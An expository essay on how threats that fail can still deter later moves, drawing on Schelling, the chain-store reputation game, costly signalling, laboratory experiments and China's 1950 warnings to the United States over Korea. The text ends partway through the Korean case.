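# Threats that fail at first and deter later moves

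## How a threat that failed can still deter

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by making them expect to lose more than they would gain. Governments threaten force or sanctions, and companies threaten lawsuits or price cuts, but the other side often goes ahead anyway. A failed threat can still affect the next decision, because the party that ignored it, and anyone who was watching, now knows more about how seriously it should have been taken.

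Suppose a farmer puts up a sign saying he will tow any car left in his yard. A driver parks there anyway to save the 10 dollars that the local car park charges. The farmer has her car towed, and she pays 100 dollars to get it back. The sign did not keep her out the first time, but she does not park there again, and two neighbours who saw the car being towed don't park there either. A similar sequence can occur between governments, though the stakes are far higher and the evidence about why anyone held back is poorer.

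### Terms

The farmer in this example is the *defender*, the party that issues the threat. The driver is the *challenger*, the party the defender wants to stop. These labels do not imply that either party is in the right. For example, a government that threatens its neighbour for signing a treaty is a defender. Parking in the yard is the *targeted action*, which the farmer wanted to prevent. A *failed threat* is one after which the challenger took the targeted action anyway, whether or not the defender then carried out the threat. A *later move* is a further step, by the same challenger or by another, that the failed threat may have deterred.

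In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence from what he called *compellence*, the use of threats or harm to make someone stop or undo what they are already doing. To deter, a defender draws a line and waits, and the other side decides when, if ever, to cross it. A compellent threat needs a deadline, and the party that makes it usually has to act first and keep up the pressure until the other side gives way. The United States had to switch from deterrence to compellence in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. It had warned against installing weapons in Cuba, but the Soviet Union put missiles there anyway, and President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade as a first step toward getting them removed.

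Giving in to a compellent threat is also more visible than giving in to a deterrent one. As Schelling noted, the Soviets could hardly claim that they had been about to remove the missiles anyway, whereas China never had to admit that American threats kept it away from Taiwan. Later moves that a challenger quietly decides against are therefore hard to study, because they leave little evidence.

Stephen Quackenbush's *Deterrence theory* (2010) uses the political scientist Patrick Morgan's distinction between two forms of deterrence. *Immediate deterrence* concerns an attack that one side is seriously considering while the other threatens to retaliate. *General deterrence* concerns attacks that nobody has yet planned, between opponents who keep armed forces to regulate their relations. When a crisis breaks out, general deterrence has already failed. A failed threat could still contribute to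 either form. It might stop an escalation days later in the same crisis, or keep the challenger from starting another crisis for years.

*Credibility* is how likely the challenger thinks the defender is to carry out the threat. Quackenbush treats it as the challenger's estimate of the probability, p, that the defender prefers fighting to backing down. If the challenger gains g when the defender backs down and loses c when the defender fights, the challenger gains on average by acting if (1 − p)g is greater than pc. The driver stood to gain 10 dollars or to lose 90, the towing fee less the parking charge she saved. Parking in the yard therefore made sense to her if she thought the chance of being towed was below one in ten.

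*Resolve* is willingness to accept losses rather than give way. A challenger cannot observe the defender's resolve directly and has to guess at it. One basis for the guess is *reputation*, which is what others infer about a party's future conduct from its past conduct. Schelling thought American commitments in the Cold War depended on one another for this reason, since Moscow would not believe that Washington would react in one place if it had failed to react in another. Political scientists dispute whether governments draw such inferences.

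A threat also needs an *assurance*, a stated or implied promise that the defender will not punish a challenger who holds back. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, Schelling wrote that pain has to appear contingent on the victim's behaviour. Someone at gunpoint has a reason to stop only if he believes that stopping will save him.

### What the defender does next

Once the challenger has taken the action the threat was meant to prevent, the defender can carry out the threat in full or in part, or drop it.

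A defender can carry out a threat in full and still lose. The Swiss of the fifteenth century fought so obstinately, even in battles they lost, that other powers hesitated to fight them. Schelling concluded that a defender with no hope of repelling an attack may still hurt the attacker enough "to deter repetition by the same opponent or anyone else". Reprisals follow the same reasoning, since they cannot undo the deed but can leave the challenger worse off than if it had not acted. Schelling supports this argument only with illustrations, and he names no invasion of Switzerland that someone planned and then abandoned.

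A threat that is only partly carried out is harder to interpret. If the farmer clamps the car for an hour and then lets it go, the driver learns that he does check his yard, but also that an hour's delay is tolerable. Similarly, when a government applies only some of the sanctions it threatened, its rival has to decide whether more will follow or these are the most it will ever face. Some defenders plan from the start to increase their resistance as the attack proceeds, so that the attacker learns how damaging it is while there is still time to turn back. Schelling observed that this works only where the attack takes time. If the challenger can finish in one irreversible action, the defender gets no second chance to prevent it and can only hope to deter a different one.

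Dropping the threat also harms a defender, even one that never quite promised to act. The United States let the Berlin Wall go up in 1961 and argued afterwards that East Germany had violated none of its essential rights. Schelling did not find this explanation fully persuasive. He also retells the story of how Rome declined to defend its Spanish ally Saguntum against Hannibal. After Hannibal's army had destroyed the town, Roman envoys asked another people in Spain, the Volciani, to side with them against Carthage. The eldest of the Volciani advised them to look for allies where nobody had heard of Saguntum.

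### Routes to later deterrence

The simplest thing a challenger can learn from a failed threat is that the defender will fight, which raises p in the formula. A driver who took the sign for a bluff and now puts the chance of a tow truck at one in two will not risk 90 dollars to save 10. How far p should rise depends on how much the defender sacrificed or risked by responding. A McNair Paper from the Institute for National Strategic Studies (1995), a research body of the American military, applies the "costly to fake principle". Mobilising troops or striking back once may demand so little that a bluffer would do it too, so only a response too demanding for a bluffer shows that the defender is resolute. From a study of Egypt and Israel, the paper concludes that short-term failures of deterrence may be necessary for long-term success.

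A challenger may also have expected a fight all along but underestimated its losses. The fight then raises c and leaves p unchanged. The Institute for National Strategic Studies paper treats this as a reputation for capability, separate from a reputation for will, and argues that it forms slowly. After a small clash, the challenger can always suppose that a general war would go differently.

The defender's real limit, which may lie some way beyond the one it announced, can also deter. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) find some indication that the early stages of an international crisis are the most volatile, because in many cases neither side yet understands the other's red lines. A challenger who acts and watches the response gets a better idea of them. Our driver might find that the farmer ignores cars beside the gate and tows whatever blocks the barn. In that case she stays away from the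 barn, so the failed threat has still deterred part of what the sign prohibited.

However, the defender can suffer if the challenger learns the wrong limit. Schelling imagined an America that let the Soviets take California, then attacked them in full force when they reached for Texas. He joked that the Soviets could sue for breach of promise, because the Americans had virtually told them they could have Texas by giving up California. A challenger that has crossed one line unharmed may expect to cross the next unharmed too, so the defender has to give it some reason to think the next line is different.

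Third parties can learn any of these things by watching. In the usual game theory model, a chain of shops fights one new competitor at a loss to scare off the others. Real onlookers must also believe that the defender would treat them as it treated the first challenger. The farmer's neighbours can assume this, but a large state that watches a defender punish a small one has less reason to.

### Routes that lead the other way

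Punishment can also teach the challenger that punishment is bearable. A delivery firm that parks in the farmer's yard every working day and has its van towed once a month comes out ahead. It treats the towing fee as rent and keeps parking there, even though the farmer carried out a credible threat. Governments also misjudge how much punishment others will bear. According to *Deterrence*, an overview for the US National Research Council (Goodpaster, Nelson and Deitchman, 1997), the United States tried to threaten North Vietnam with unacceptable damage but generally underestimated how much damage the North Vietnamese would accept. It may also have misunderstood what kind of damage they minded. A single reprisal can therefore make the challenger expect punishment to be more likely (a higher p) but less harmful (a lower c), and its next decision depends on which estimate changed more.

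A harsh punishment carries a different risk, which is that it may leave the challenger with nothing more to lose. Let h be the loss the challenger expects to suffer even if it behaves. It does better by acting now whenever (1 − p)g − pc is greater than −h. At even odds of a tow truck, the driver expects to lose 40 dollars on average by using the yard, so she stays out. If the farmer has also taken to harassing her on the public road, and she expects that to cost her more than 40 dollars, she may as well use the yard. Schelling had once half persuaded one of his children to behave by hinting at his anger, until another child pointed out that "Daddy's mad already". A defender that imposes its whole penalty at once, and gives no sign of when it will stop, shows its resolve but has nothing further to threaten.

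The third danger is that the challenger arms itself in response. The Institute for National Strategic Studies paper reports that leaders who have lost a war tend at first to blame their own military organisation rather than credit the defender's strength. They correct the faults, or acquire new weapons that might offset the defender's advantage, and believe they can try again. On this account, it takes repeated failures to convince them that the disadvantage will last. This may be partly right, but it makes the paper's larger claim hard to test. If each new attack counts as another lesson on the way to eventual deterrence, it is hard to say how many attacks would show that the challenger was not learning.

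### Four questions for every case

To tell these possibilities apart in a historical episode, one has to ask:

1. What did the defender threaten, and against what action?
2. What did the defender then do, and at what cost to itself?
3. Did the challenger want to make a later move?
4. What evidence ties the challenger's restraint to the earlier episode and not to something else?

Goodpaster and colleagues begin any analysis of deterrence by asking who is trying to deter whom from doing what, and by what means. The first question here is similar. The answer has to come from what the defender said and did before the action the threat was meant to prevent, since defenders have good reason to recall their aims as modest afterwards. How much the defender sacrifices in responding also matters, because an easy response is weak evidence of resolve.

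Whether a threat deterred a further move often depends on whether the challenger wanted to make one. As Quackenbush points out, nobody needs to deter a state that is satisfied with the status quo, and a challenger that has just taken what it wanted may be satisfied. *Dancing in the Dark* (Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, 2023) compares the difficulty of explaining why no attack came to the Sherlock Holmes story about the dog that did not bark. An adversary may not attack because it never intended to, because it lacked the capability or resolve, or because it held back for reasons of its own.

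A *selection effect* is a distortion that arises because we can observe only the cases in which the parties chose to enter a dispute. In *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, Fearon (2002) argues that challengers consider a defender's likely response before they start a dispute. Those who are easily frightened don't start one, and those who challenge a defender they already expect to fight are unusually determined. Within a sample of crises, threats will therefore tend to fail where they are most credible. Someone who looked only at those crises could conclude that credible threats do not work, when such threats may have prevented many others.

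A dispute that Fearon describes shows how much depends on the fourth question. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett studied 58 crises in which a state threatened to defend another country against attack, and counted 34 successes. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same material and accepted only 10 of the cases as genuine attempts at deterrence, with at most two successes. Both pairs used the same definition of success, but Huth and Russett inferred intentions from public statements and troop movements, while Lebow and Stein wanted other historical evidence that the attacker had seriously meant to attack. In *Deterrence: The Elusive Dependent Variable* (1990), Lebow and Stein complained that empirical studies had paid too little attention to whether their data were valid and reliable.

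It is even harder to establish that a threat deterred later moves, because the challenger often made no visible preparations for them. The best evidence would be a record from the challenger's side showing that its leaders considered a plan and rejected it because of what had happened before. Preparations that stopped soon after the defender's response are weaker evidence, but still useful. The absence of a further move is very weak evidence.

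### Why a limit on the conflict proves little

Almost every conflict stops short of something worse. If people defending a threat can name that worse outcome afterwards and claim the threat deterred it, no threat ever fails and the claim cannot be tested. Ward Wilson (2013) calls this moving the goal posts in *Ward Wilson Wednesdays Part 4*. When the Korean War broke out in 1950, the United States sent B-29 bombers, the type that had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, to bases in Asia and let the news out. Some people argue that the move was meant to keep the Soviet Union out of the war, and that it worked. But China entered the war. Wilson has heard others reply that the purpose was to keep China from invading Taiwan while it fought in Korea, so the threat worked after all.

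Wilson is a determined critic of nuclear deterrence, but his argument does not show that limited threats never succeed. A government may sincerely want only to keep a war from spreading. Vesna Danilovic, in *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* (2001), also counts compromise as a midpoint between success and failure. The claim that a failed threat deterred a later move requires a move that somebody identified at the time, either from the defender's warnings or from signs that the challenger was considering it.

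A letter from President George H. W. Bush to Saddam Hussein before the 1991 Gulf War comes closer to a fair test, because it listed the forbidden acts in advance. Wilson reads it as forbidding three: using chemical or biological weapons, setting fire to the oil wells, and terrorist attacks on America's friends and allies. Iraq burned the wells and fired missiles at Israeli civilians, but did not use chemical or biological weapons. General Kevin Chilton, a former commander of US nuclear forces, cited Iraq's decision not to use those weapons as proof that deterrence works, while Wilson counts one success in three. Even that success is uncertain without evidence from the Iraqi side that Saddam Hussein wanted to use the weapons and that the letter stopped him.

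## The chain-store model: fighting one entrant to deter the next

A defender usually loses by carrying out a threat, and a challenger who knows this has reason to doubt it. But fighting one challenger at a loss may be worthwhile if it deters the next. Economists have studied this possibility since the 1970s using the example of a chain that owns the only shop in each of several towns. In each town one local firm, the entrant, can challenge the chain by opening a rival shop. The chain can then share the market or start a price war that hurts both firms. The chain defends its position by threatening a price war, and the threat fails whenever an entrant opens a shop.

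### Selten's paradox

The economist Reinhard Selten published the chain-store game in 1978. In Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), an entrant gets 0 if it stays out, *b* if the chain lets it in and *b* − 1 if the chain fights, where *b* is between 0 and 1. The chain gets *a*, which is more than 1, from a town that nobody enters, 0 from a town it shares and −1 from a town where it fights. The entrants decide one after another, and each sees what happened in the earlier towns.

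With only one town, once the rival shop is open, the chain gets 0 if it gives way and −1 if it fights, so it gives way. The entrant foresees this and comes in. The chain could announce that it will fight, and if the entrant believed it and stayed out, the chain wouldn't have to fight. But the entrant has no reason to believe the threat, because the chain would not want to carry it out if the entrant came in.

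Selten showed that a chain with stores in 20 towns never fights an entrant, although one would expect it to fight early on to deter later ones. In the last town the chain has no later entrants to deter, so it gives way there whatever it did before. A fight in the 19th town therefore cannot change what happens in the 20th, and the chain gives way in the 19th too. The same argument applies to each earlier town, so every entrant comes in.

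Milgrom and Roberts (1981), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that this is odd, because even if the chain had fought every previous entrant, the next one would still expect it to give way. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, imagines that the chain has fought the first 100 of 1,000 entrants, and asks what entrant 101 should do when the theory has been wrong 100 times in a row.

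Milgrom and Roberts trace the paradox to the assumption of common knowledge, meaning that every firm knows the chain does better by giving way, knows that the others know it, and so on. Weakening this assumption even slightly can undo the result. Kreps and Wilson report that the chain may still fight when every entrant knows that it dislikes fighting, if the entrants are unsure whether the others know this too.

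### What a small doubt changes

In Kreps and Wilson's main model, the entrants think there is a probability p that the chain gains from fighting. Such a *tough* chain always fights. An *ordinary* chain has the payoffs above and would rather not fight. The chain knows which kind it is, but the entrants can judge only by what it does.

The last entrant faces the same decision as the driver outside the farmer's yard. It gains b if the chain gives way and loses 1 − b if the chain fights. Only a tough chain would fight in the last town, so the entrant enters if p is less than b. The driver's payoffs correspond to b = 0.1.

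Suppose that two entrants remain and p is below b. In equilibrium, an ordinary chain cannot always give in at this point, because a fight would then prove that the chain was tough and keep the last entrant out, which would make fighting worthwhile. It cannot always fight either, because a fight would then prove nothing and the last entrant would come in anyway. It therefore fights some of the time, just often enough that a fight raises p to exactly b. The last entrant is then indifferent between entering and staying out, and it stays out with probability 1/a. This gives the chain an expected gain of 1, which balances the 1 it loses by fighting.

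The threshold follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. For a fight to raise p to b, the overall chance of a fight, counting both kinds of chain, has to be p/b. The entrant comes in if that chance is less than b, so when p is less than b². The same reasoning gives a threshold of b³ one town earlier. With n entrants left, the next one stays out if p exceeds bⁿ.

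Since b is between 0 and 1, this threshold falls quickly as n rises. If b is 0.5 and ten entrants remain, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is tough is enough to keep the next one out. If three drivers with the first driver's payoffs have yet to choose where to park, any such chance above one in a thousand would be enough to deter the next one.

### A worked example

Take b = 0.5, a = 2 and p = 0.1. As long as no one has entered, the entrants behave as follows.

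| Entrants left | Threshold, 0.5ⁿ | Next entrant when p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.031 | stays out |
| 4 | 0.063 | stays out |
| 3 | 0.125 | enters |
| 2 | 0.25 | enters |
| 1 | 0.5 | enters |

When three entrants remain, the next one enters. A tough chain fights it, and an ordinary chain fights with probability (0.1 × 0.75)/(0.9 × 0.25), or one third. The overall chance of a fight is 0.4, so the entrant expects to gain 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1 by entering. If the chain gives way, p, the probability that it is tough, drops to zero and the last two entrants both enter. If it fights, p rises from 0.10 to 0.25. At that level the following entrant is indifferent between entering and staying out, and it stays out half the time.

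Overall, there is a one in five chance that the chain fights the first entrant and the second one stays away. If the second stays away, the last entrant still comes in, because nobody has tested the chain again and p is still 0.25, below 0.5. If the second entrant does enter, an ordinary chain again fights with probability one third. Another fight would raise p to 0.5 and give the chain an even chance of keeping the last town to itself.

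The chain earns most of its profit before any of this happens. With 20 towns, the first 17 entrants stay out and an ordinary chain collects 34 of a possible 40. It would have earned nothing if the entrants had been certain it was ordinary.

When many towns remain, everyone expects even an ordinary chain to fight, so entrants learn nothing from a fight and p doesn't change. An ordinary chain would fight at this stage only because giving way would ruin its reputation. Near the end, when a fight is less certain, p rises after one. A failed threat therefore adds to a defender's reputation only if the challenger had some reason to expect the defender to give way.

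### How much depends on the assumptions

Kreps and Wilson admit that they "loaded the deck" by building a model in which a single concession proves that the chain is ordinary, and fighting later cannot restore its reputation. They think this fragility makes reputation so powerful, because a defender that would lose its reputation by conceding once will fight over a single town. Real challengers may be more forgiving, especially if the defender conceded something it hardly cared about. The model cannot represent this case, because every town is worth the same to the chain.

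The result also depends on what kind of chain the entrants think they might face. Wolitzky notes that a small chance of facing one that always gives way would not deter entry. Kreps and Wilson suspect that a theorist could get almost any result by choosing the entrants' doubt cleverly enough, and they say that game theory offers no way to make that choice. They also have to rule out some perverse equilibria in which entrants treat a fight as a sign of weakness.

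Entrants may also learn about the chain from other sources. Dilmé and Kolb (2025), in *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, add public news about the chain's type after each town. This hurts an ordinary chain because the news will eventually reveal its type, but a longer series of towns still gives it more reason to fight. They find that a long enough series keeps out every early entrant only if the loss from fighting is below a certain level. Above that level, the first entrant comes in whenever p is low enough, however many towns remain. A government whose debates and budgets are public may be in a similar position, because its rivals can estimate its resolve without waiting for a crisis.

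Milgrom and Roberts mention some episodes that resemble the model. Government inquiries early in the twentieth century found that shipping lines had used "fighting ships" to undercut new competitors, though Milgrom and Roberts concede that it is hard to tell whether the lines were thinking of future entrants at all. When Procter & Gamble brought its Folger's coffee to the eastern United States, fierce price wars broke out with Maxwell House. Milgrom and Roberts think these may well have been central to Procter & Gamble's decision not to enter New York City, an obvious next market, but they cite no record of why the company stopped.

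The model may also explain why such episodes are rare. Milgrom and Roberts show that as doubt about the chain shrinks towards zero, so does the chance of a price war, although the prospect of one can still deter entry. Some entrants in their model expect to profit even in a price war, so they enter whatever the chain's reputation, much as in Fearon's selection effect.

### How often the threat can fail

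Kreps and Wilson had to work out the whole equilibrium, town by town. Levine and Fudenberg (1989) avoided this in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* by asking how badly a defender could do if it fought every time, whatever else the challengers might believe about it.

In the chain-store game, an entrant comes in only if it puts the chance of a fight at b or less. If the chain then fights, Bayes' rule divides p by that chance, so p grows by a factor of at least 1/b. After m such fights, a starting value of p has grown to at least p/bᵐ. A probability cannot exceed 1, so m can be at most ln(p)/ln(b).

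With b = 0.5 and p = 0.1, the formula gives 3.3, so a chain that always fights faces at most three entries, however many towns it has. If p is 0.01, it faces at most six. The limit is much higher if entrants have little to lose from a fight. With b = 0.9 and p = 0.1, the chain may have to fight 21 times.

The limit covers all failures over the life of the chain, whenever they occur. It holds even if entrants never become convinced that the chain is tough. As Wolitzky explains, they only have to expect it to fight in the next town, for whatever reason. The chain will not necessarily always fight, but it could, so in equilibrium it cannot do much worse than if it did.

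Whether fighting is worthwhile depends on the defender's patience. Suppose the chain values income from the next town at 99 per cent of income from this one, and its three fights all come first. With a = 2, always fighting earns it an average of at least 1.91 per town, compared with 2 if nobody ever entered. If it values the next town at only half as much as the present one, the same calculation gives −0.63, and it would do better to share every market. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) stresses that the original result depends heavily on the defender expecting to play for a very long time. If the chain could go out of business early, it might bear the losses from fighting but not survive until entrants stay away. A leader who expects to lose office soon has a similar problem.

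The argument also assumes that each challenger cares only about its own turn and that everyone can see what the defender did, but neither assumption holds in most international disputes.

### When the same rival comes back

A state that backs down can usually challenge the same opponent again later. In Kreps and Wilson's game, a single rival with 20 chances to enter behaves just like 20 separate firms if everybody knows the rival's payoffs. But suppose the chain is also unsure about the rival, and there is a probability q that the rival is determined, meaning that it profits from entering even when the chain fights. An ordinary rival may then enter repeatedly and accept its losses, hoping that the chain will mistake it for a determined one and give way.

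Kreps and Wilson show that this leads to a war of attrition. Each side prefers the other to quit first, and each round of fighting makes both look more determined. In a continuous-time version, the two sides are evenly matched when q equals p raised to the power b/((1 − b)a), which in the worked example is the square root of p. A chain with p = 0.1 is evenly matched against a rival with q of about 0.32. If q is only 0.1, the rival gives up at once about 68 per cent of the time. If q is above 0.32, the chain may give up at once instead. Fighting a lasting rival can therefore provoke further challenges in the short run, because the rival also has a reputation to protect.

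Klaus Schmidt (1993) studied what happens when the lasting rival is patient and the defender is far more patient. In Wolitzky's account of this work, a rival may become sure that the defender will punish each challenge but still not know how the defender would treat it if it stopped. If it suspects that the defender would punish it even more severely for giving in, it has no reason to give in, however often the defender has carried out its threats.

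Schmidt found that the defender can overcome this if the threatened punishment is already the worst it can do to a rival that responds as well as it can. Holding back then cannot leave the rival any worse off. The plain chain-store game meets this condition, because an entrant that stays out gets 0 and the chain cannot reduce that. Disputes between governments seldom meet it, because a state that holds back may still face sanctions or attack. A defender that wants a failed threat to deter the same rival later therefore needs both a record of fighting and a believable assurance that it will not punish the rival for holding back.

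### When conduct is hard to observe

Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, uses the example of a restaurant whose customers can tell whether the meal is good but cannot see how hard the cook works. Even a hard-working cook sometimes serves a bad meal. A patient restaurant can still profit from a reputation for effort, because customers who keep eating well will eventually expect good food.

However, Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved in 2004 that such a reputation does not last if the cook is really an ordinary one who would rather make less effort. After years of good meals, customers blame a bad one on chance, so the cook can save some effort now and then at little risk. But the lapses continue, and customers eventually learn from the extra bad meals what kind of cook they have. By then the restaurant may have had many profitable years, so this result does not contradict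 Levine and Fudenberg's.

The same could happen to a government that retaliates in secret or through proxies. Its rivals cannot be sure whether it has responded, so it can sometimes let a challenge pass without revealing that it did, until the pattern becomes clear. Wolitzky describes two ways reputation can survive. If there is always a small chance that the defender's type has changed, as when a new government takes office, past lapses never show conclusively how it will respond now. Reputation can also recover if observers remember only recent conduct, but the defender may then keep rebuilding trust and exploiting it indefinitely.

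### Threats made only of words

Nobody in the chain-store game has to say anything, whereas the farmer put up a sign. A farmer who never meant to call a tow truck could have put up the same one. Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) note in *Designing Signals for Deterrence* that a state that would back down has the same incentive to say it will fight as one that would fight.

Anne Sartori proposed an answer in *The Might of the Pen* (2002). A government caught bluffing loses its reputation for honesty, and others ignore what it says for some time afterwards. Since it will want to be believed in later disputes, it has a reason to save its threats for issues it would really fight over. Suppose a government would gain 10 from a successful bluff and lose 30 if it were caught, because its words would no longer deter others. It should then bluff only if it thinks the bluff has more than a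 three in four chance of working.

In the chain-store model, an ordinary chain that gives way to an entrant loses its reputation entirely. In Sartori's theory, however, a government that lets a minor matter go without making a threat keeps its reputation for honesty and can use it later. It damages that reputation if it makes a threat and then backs down.

In *Honest Threats* (2002), Alexandra Guisinger and Alastair Smith ask whether this reputation belongs to the leader or the country. If it belongs to the leader, voters can restore their country's credibility by replacing a leader who has bluffed, which gives leaders who want to stay in office another reason not to bluff. Foreign governments would then have less reason to hold one leader's empty threat against the next.

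### Costly signals

A defender can also do something a bluffer would be unwilling to do. Fearon distinguished two such signals in 1997. A government *sinks costs* when it spends resources it will not get back, for instance on mobilising troops or holding exercises. It *ties its hands* when it arranges to suffer a penalty if it backs down, for instance by staking its prestige on a public promise. Political scientists call this penalty an *audience cost*.

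Suppose a resolute government would gain 10 from convincing its rival, and an irresolute one only 4. An exercise costing 5 would distinguish the two, because only the resolute government would find it worthwhile. Tying hands seems less of a burden, since a government incurs the audience cost only if a rival challenges it and it then retreats. Fearon found that tying hands gives the defender a higher payoff on average.

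If the audience cost is very large, even an irresolute government would rather fight than retreat. This deters many challengers, but when one attacks anyway, the two sides fight a war that they could have avoided. If the audience cost is small, an irresolute government can bluff and back down without losing much. Challengers then test threats more often, and sometimes end up at war with a government that meant its threat. Sawada and colleagues review the evidence and conclude that audience costs exist, but they find less support for the view that these costs are usually large enough to commit a government.

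One proposed alternative is for a government to commit itself to a rule for sinking costs before it knows how resolute it will be in a particular dispute. The rule might order an exercise only if the government turns out to be resolute. Since the government cannot change its signal afterwards, the exercise no longer has to be too expensive for a bluffer, and the smallest visible action is enough. If the government is resolute nine times out of ten, it can save even more by reversing the rule, so that it holds an exercise only when it is irresolute and signals resolve by doing nothing.

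According to Sawada and colleagues, this scheme gives the defender a better result than audience costs whenever those are too small to prevent bluffing, and it also makes war less likely. But it is hard to make a government keep to the rule once it knows that the rule will reveal its weakness. They suggest laws or automated systems, and point to the American system of defence readiness levels as a partial precedent. During the Cuban missile crisis, the American alert was using up large amounts of spare parts, but Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, warned that the Soviets would notice at once if it were lowered. American officials could still choose the alert level to suit the message they wanted to send, though, and the proposal would remove that freedom.

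Slantchev argues in *Military Threats* that military moves differ from words because they prepare a state to fight as well as send a signal. He concludes that token deployments are unlikely to work, and that a powerful state may need to mobilise far more force than the issue seems to deserve. Mobilising on that scale is expensive, and some leaders may decide that going to war is easier than making such a threat.

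Slantchev models two states that confront each other only once, so his results do not directly show how a failed threat affects the next dispute, but some effects are easy to guess. Troops that a defender moved into place may remain there after the first threat fails and make a later attack harder. A defender that exposed itself to a penalty for retreating, and then retreated, has shown that it would rather accept the penalty than fight.

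### Laboratory tests

Experiments avoid a main difficulty with historical cases, because the researcher sets the payoffs and knows who would gain from a challenge. Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt tested the theory with loans instead of shops in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (1988). One borrower dealt with eight lenders in turn, and each could see whether the borrower had repaid the earlier ones. Most borrowers would earn more in any one round by keeping the money, but a randomly chosen minority were paid more for repaying.

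The others had a reason to imitate this minority, just as an ordinary chain has a reason to imitate a tough one. With practice they behaved much as the theory predicts, repaying early loans and defaulting more often towards the end. The lenders were more trusting than the payoffs warranted, acting as if about 17 per cent of the borrowers who would gain by defaulting could be relied on to repay anyway. People seem to doubt that others will always act on their payoffs, even when the experimenter has told them the odds, which supports Kreps and Wilson's assumption that common knowledge is rare.

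Mark Isaac and Vernon Smith looked for predatory pricing in a laboratory market and found none. Yun Joo Jung, John Kagel and Dan Levin later ran the chain-store game itself for *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing* (1994), and they often saw predatory pricing when entrants were unsure which kind of chain they faced. Players who lost money by fighting still fought early entrants to discourage later ones.

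Dustin Tingley and Barbara Walter brought the game to political science in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* (2011). They varied the number of entrants, since a defender with more challengers to come should be more willing to fight. Defenders generally built reputations and benefited from doing so, but some did not respond to the number of entrants as the model predicts. Tingley and Walter suggest that people differ in their preferences and in how far ahead they reason. Leaders presumably differ in the same ways, and they also have to guess how many challenges are still to come.

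*Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (2011), a companion experiment, let defenders send threats that cost nothing. The threats kept some entrants out in the early rounds, although in theory entrants should have ignored them. Defenders who had made a threat also became more willing to fight.

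## China's warnings to the United States over Korea and Vietnam, 1950 to 1968

In October 1950 China warned the United States not to send troops into North Korea, and in 1964 it warned against attacks on North Vietnam. The Americans went ahead both times. China fought them for almost three years in Korea, but it did little more than protest the attacks on North Vietnam. Even so, the United States never invaded North Vietnam on the ground, although it had half a million soldiers fighting in the South by 1968. In this case China is the defender, the United States is the challenger, and the later move is an invasion of North Vietnam.

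### The warning through Panikkar

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950 across the 38th parallel, the line that divided them. An American-led United Nations force held on around the port of Pusan, then landed at Inchon, far behind the North Korean lines, on 15 September. Two weeks later it had recaptured Seoul and was close to the parallel. By then, President Truman had authorised the force's commander, General Douglas MacArthur, to go on into the North unless the Soviet Union or China intervened or seemed about to (Ovodenko, *(Mis)interpreting Threats*, 2007).

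Zhou Enlai, China's premier and foreign minister, first gave a general warning in public. China Mail's *S. Koreans Cross 38th Parallel* (1950) quoted him as saying that China would not stand idle if imperialists invaded its neighbour. At one in the morning on 3 October, he sent for K. M. Panikkar, the Indian ambassador, because Beijing and Washington had no diplomatic relations. According to the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), Zhou said that if American troops crossed the parallel, China could not sit by and would *guan*, which means to take charge of something or make it one's business.

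Washington received a more specific version of the warning. James Webb, the acting secretary of state, told American embassies in a *Circular telegram* (1950) that China would send troops across the frontier if American forces crossed the parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. Kim, in *China's Intervention in the Korean War Revisited*, did not find this exemption in any Chinese document.

American forces advanced into North Korea from 8 October. Later that month Chinese troops began slipping across the Yalu, the river on the border. They fought briefly and broke off. In *Washington Deterred*, Walton (2002) thinks this was probably a further warning. It also failed, and MacArthur's forces resumed their advance on 24 November. Three days later the Chinese attacked in strength and drove them back south. An American army history on Korean War Online puts the Chinese force at about 300,000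 and quotes MacArthur's admission that he faced "an entirely new war".

Soviet and Chinese archives suggest that Zhou's warning was much less firm than it later seemed. On the night of 2 October, a few hours before Zhou saw Panikkar, Mao Zedong told Stalin through the Soviet ambassador that China would not send troops. Kim concludes that Zhou hoped to stop the Americans at the parallel so that China would not have to fight. The historians Chen Jian and William Stueck think Zhou was trying to gain time while China finished its preparations, in which case the threat was sincere. China's leaders decided to intervene on 5 October, called the operation off on 12 October after Stalin said he would not provide air cover for at least two months, and decided the next day to go ahead after all.

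Kim lists Washington's disregard of the warning among the reasons for China's decision on 5 October to enter the war, along with the approaching American advance and pressure from Stalin. By 13 October Mao hoped that the Americans would halt once they learned that Chinese troops were in the northern mountains, so that China could hold that area without a battle. But the Chinese hid most of their army from MacArthur, so those troops could not deter him.

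### Why Washington took it for a bluff

Many American officials distrusted Panikkar. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) suspected the Chinese of using him to plant a story that would influence American and British policy. The United Nations was about to vote on the advance, so a threat at that moment could easily look like lobbying.

The warning also came late, six days after Truman had authorised the crossing. Panikkar pointed out to Zhou that the Indian government would need 18 hours to act, while the Americans might cross within 12. Zhou replied that this was the Americans' affair. On 4 October Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, told British officials that it was too late to halt the operation, that hesitating would be riskier than going on, and that the Chinese were probably bluffing. But American forces did not advance for another four days, so Washington still had time to stop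 them. American officials had also reasoned that China's best chance to intervene was in the summer, when a large Chinese force might have overrun the defenders of Pusan. Since China had not intervened then, they thought it unlikely to enter a war that its ally was now losing.

American officials knew China had enough soldiers to intervene in Korea. On 8 September the CIA counted 210,000 of them across the border in Manchuria and called intervention "well within Peking's capabilities". But officials doubted that China would dare to use them against Americans, or that the Soviet Union, whose approval they thought China needed, would risk a general war. John Muccio, the American ambassador in Seoul, thought the Chinese would not want to fight American forces. The consul general in Hong Kong believed they had put troops in Manchuria for show. Acheson thought a Chinese attack would be "sheer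 madness".

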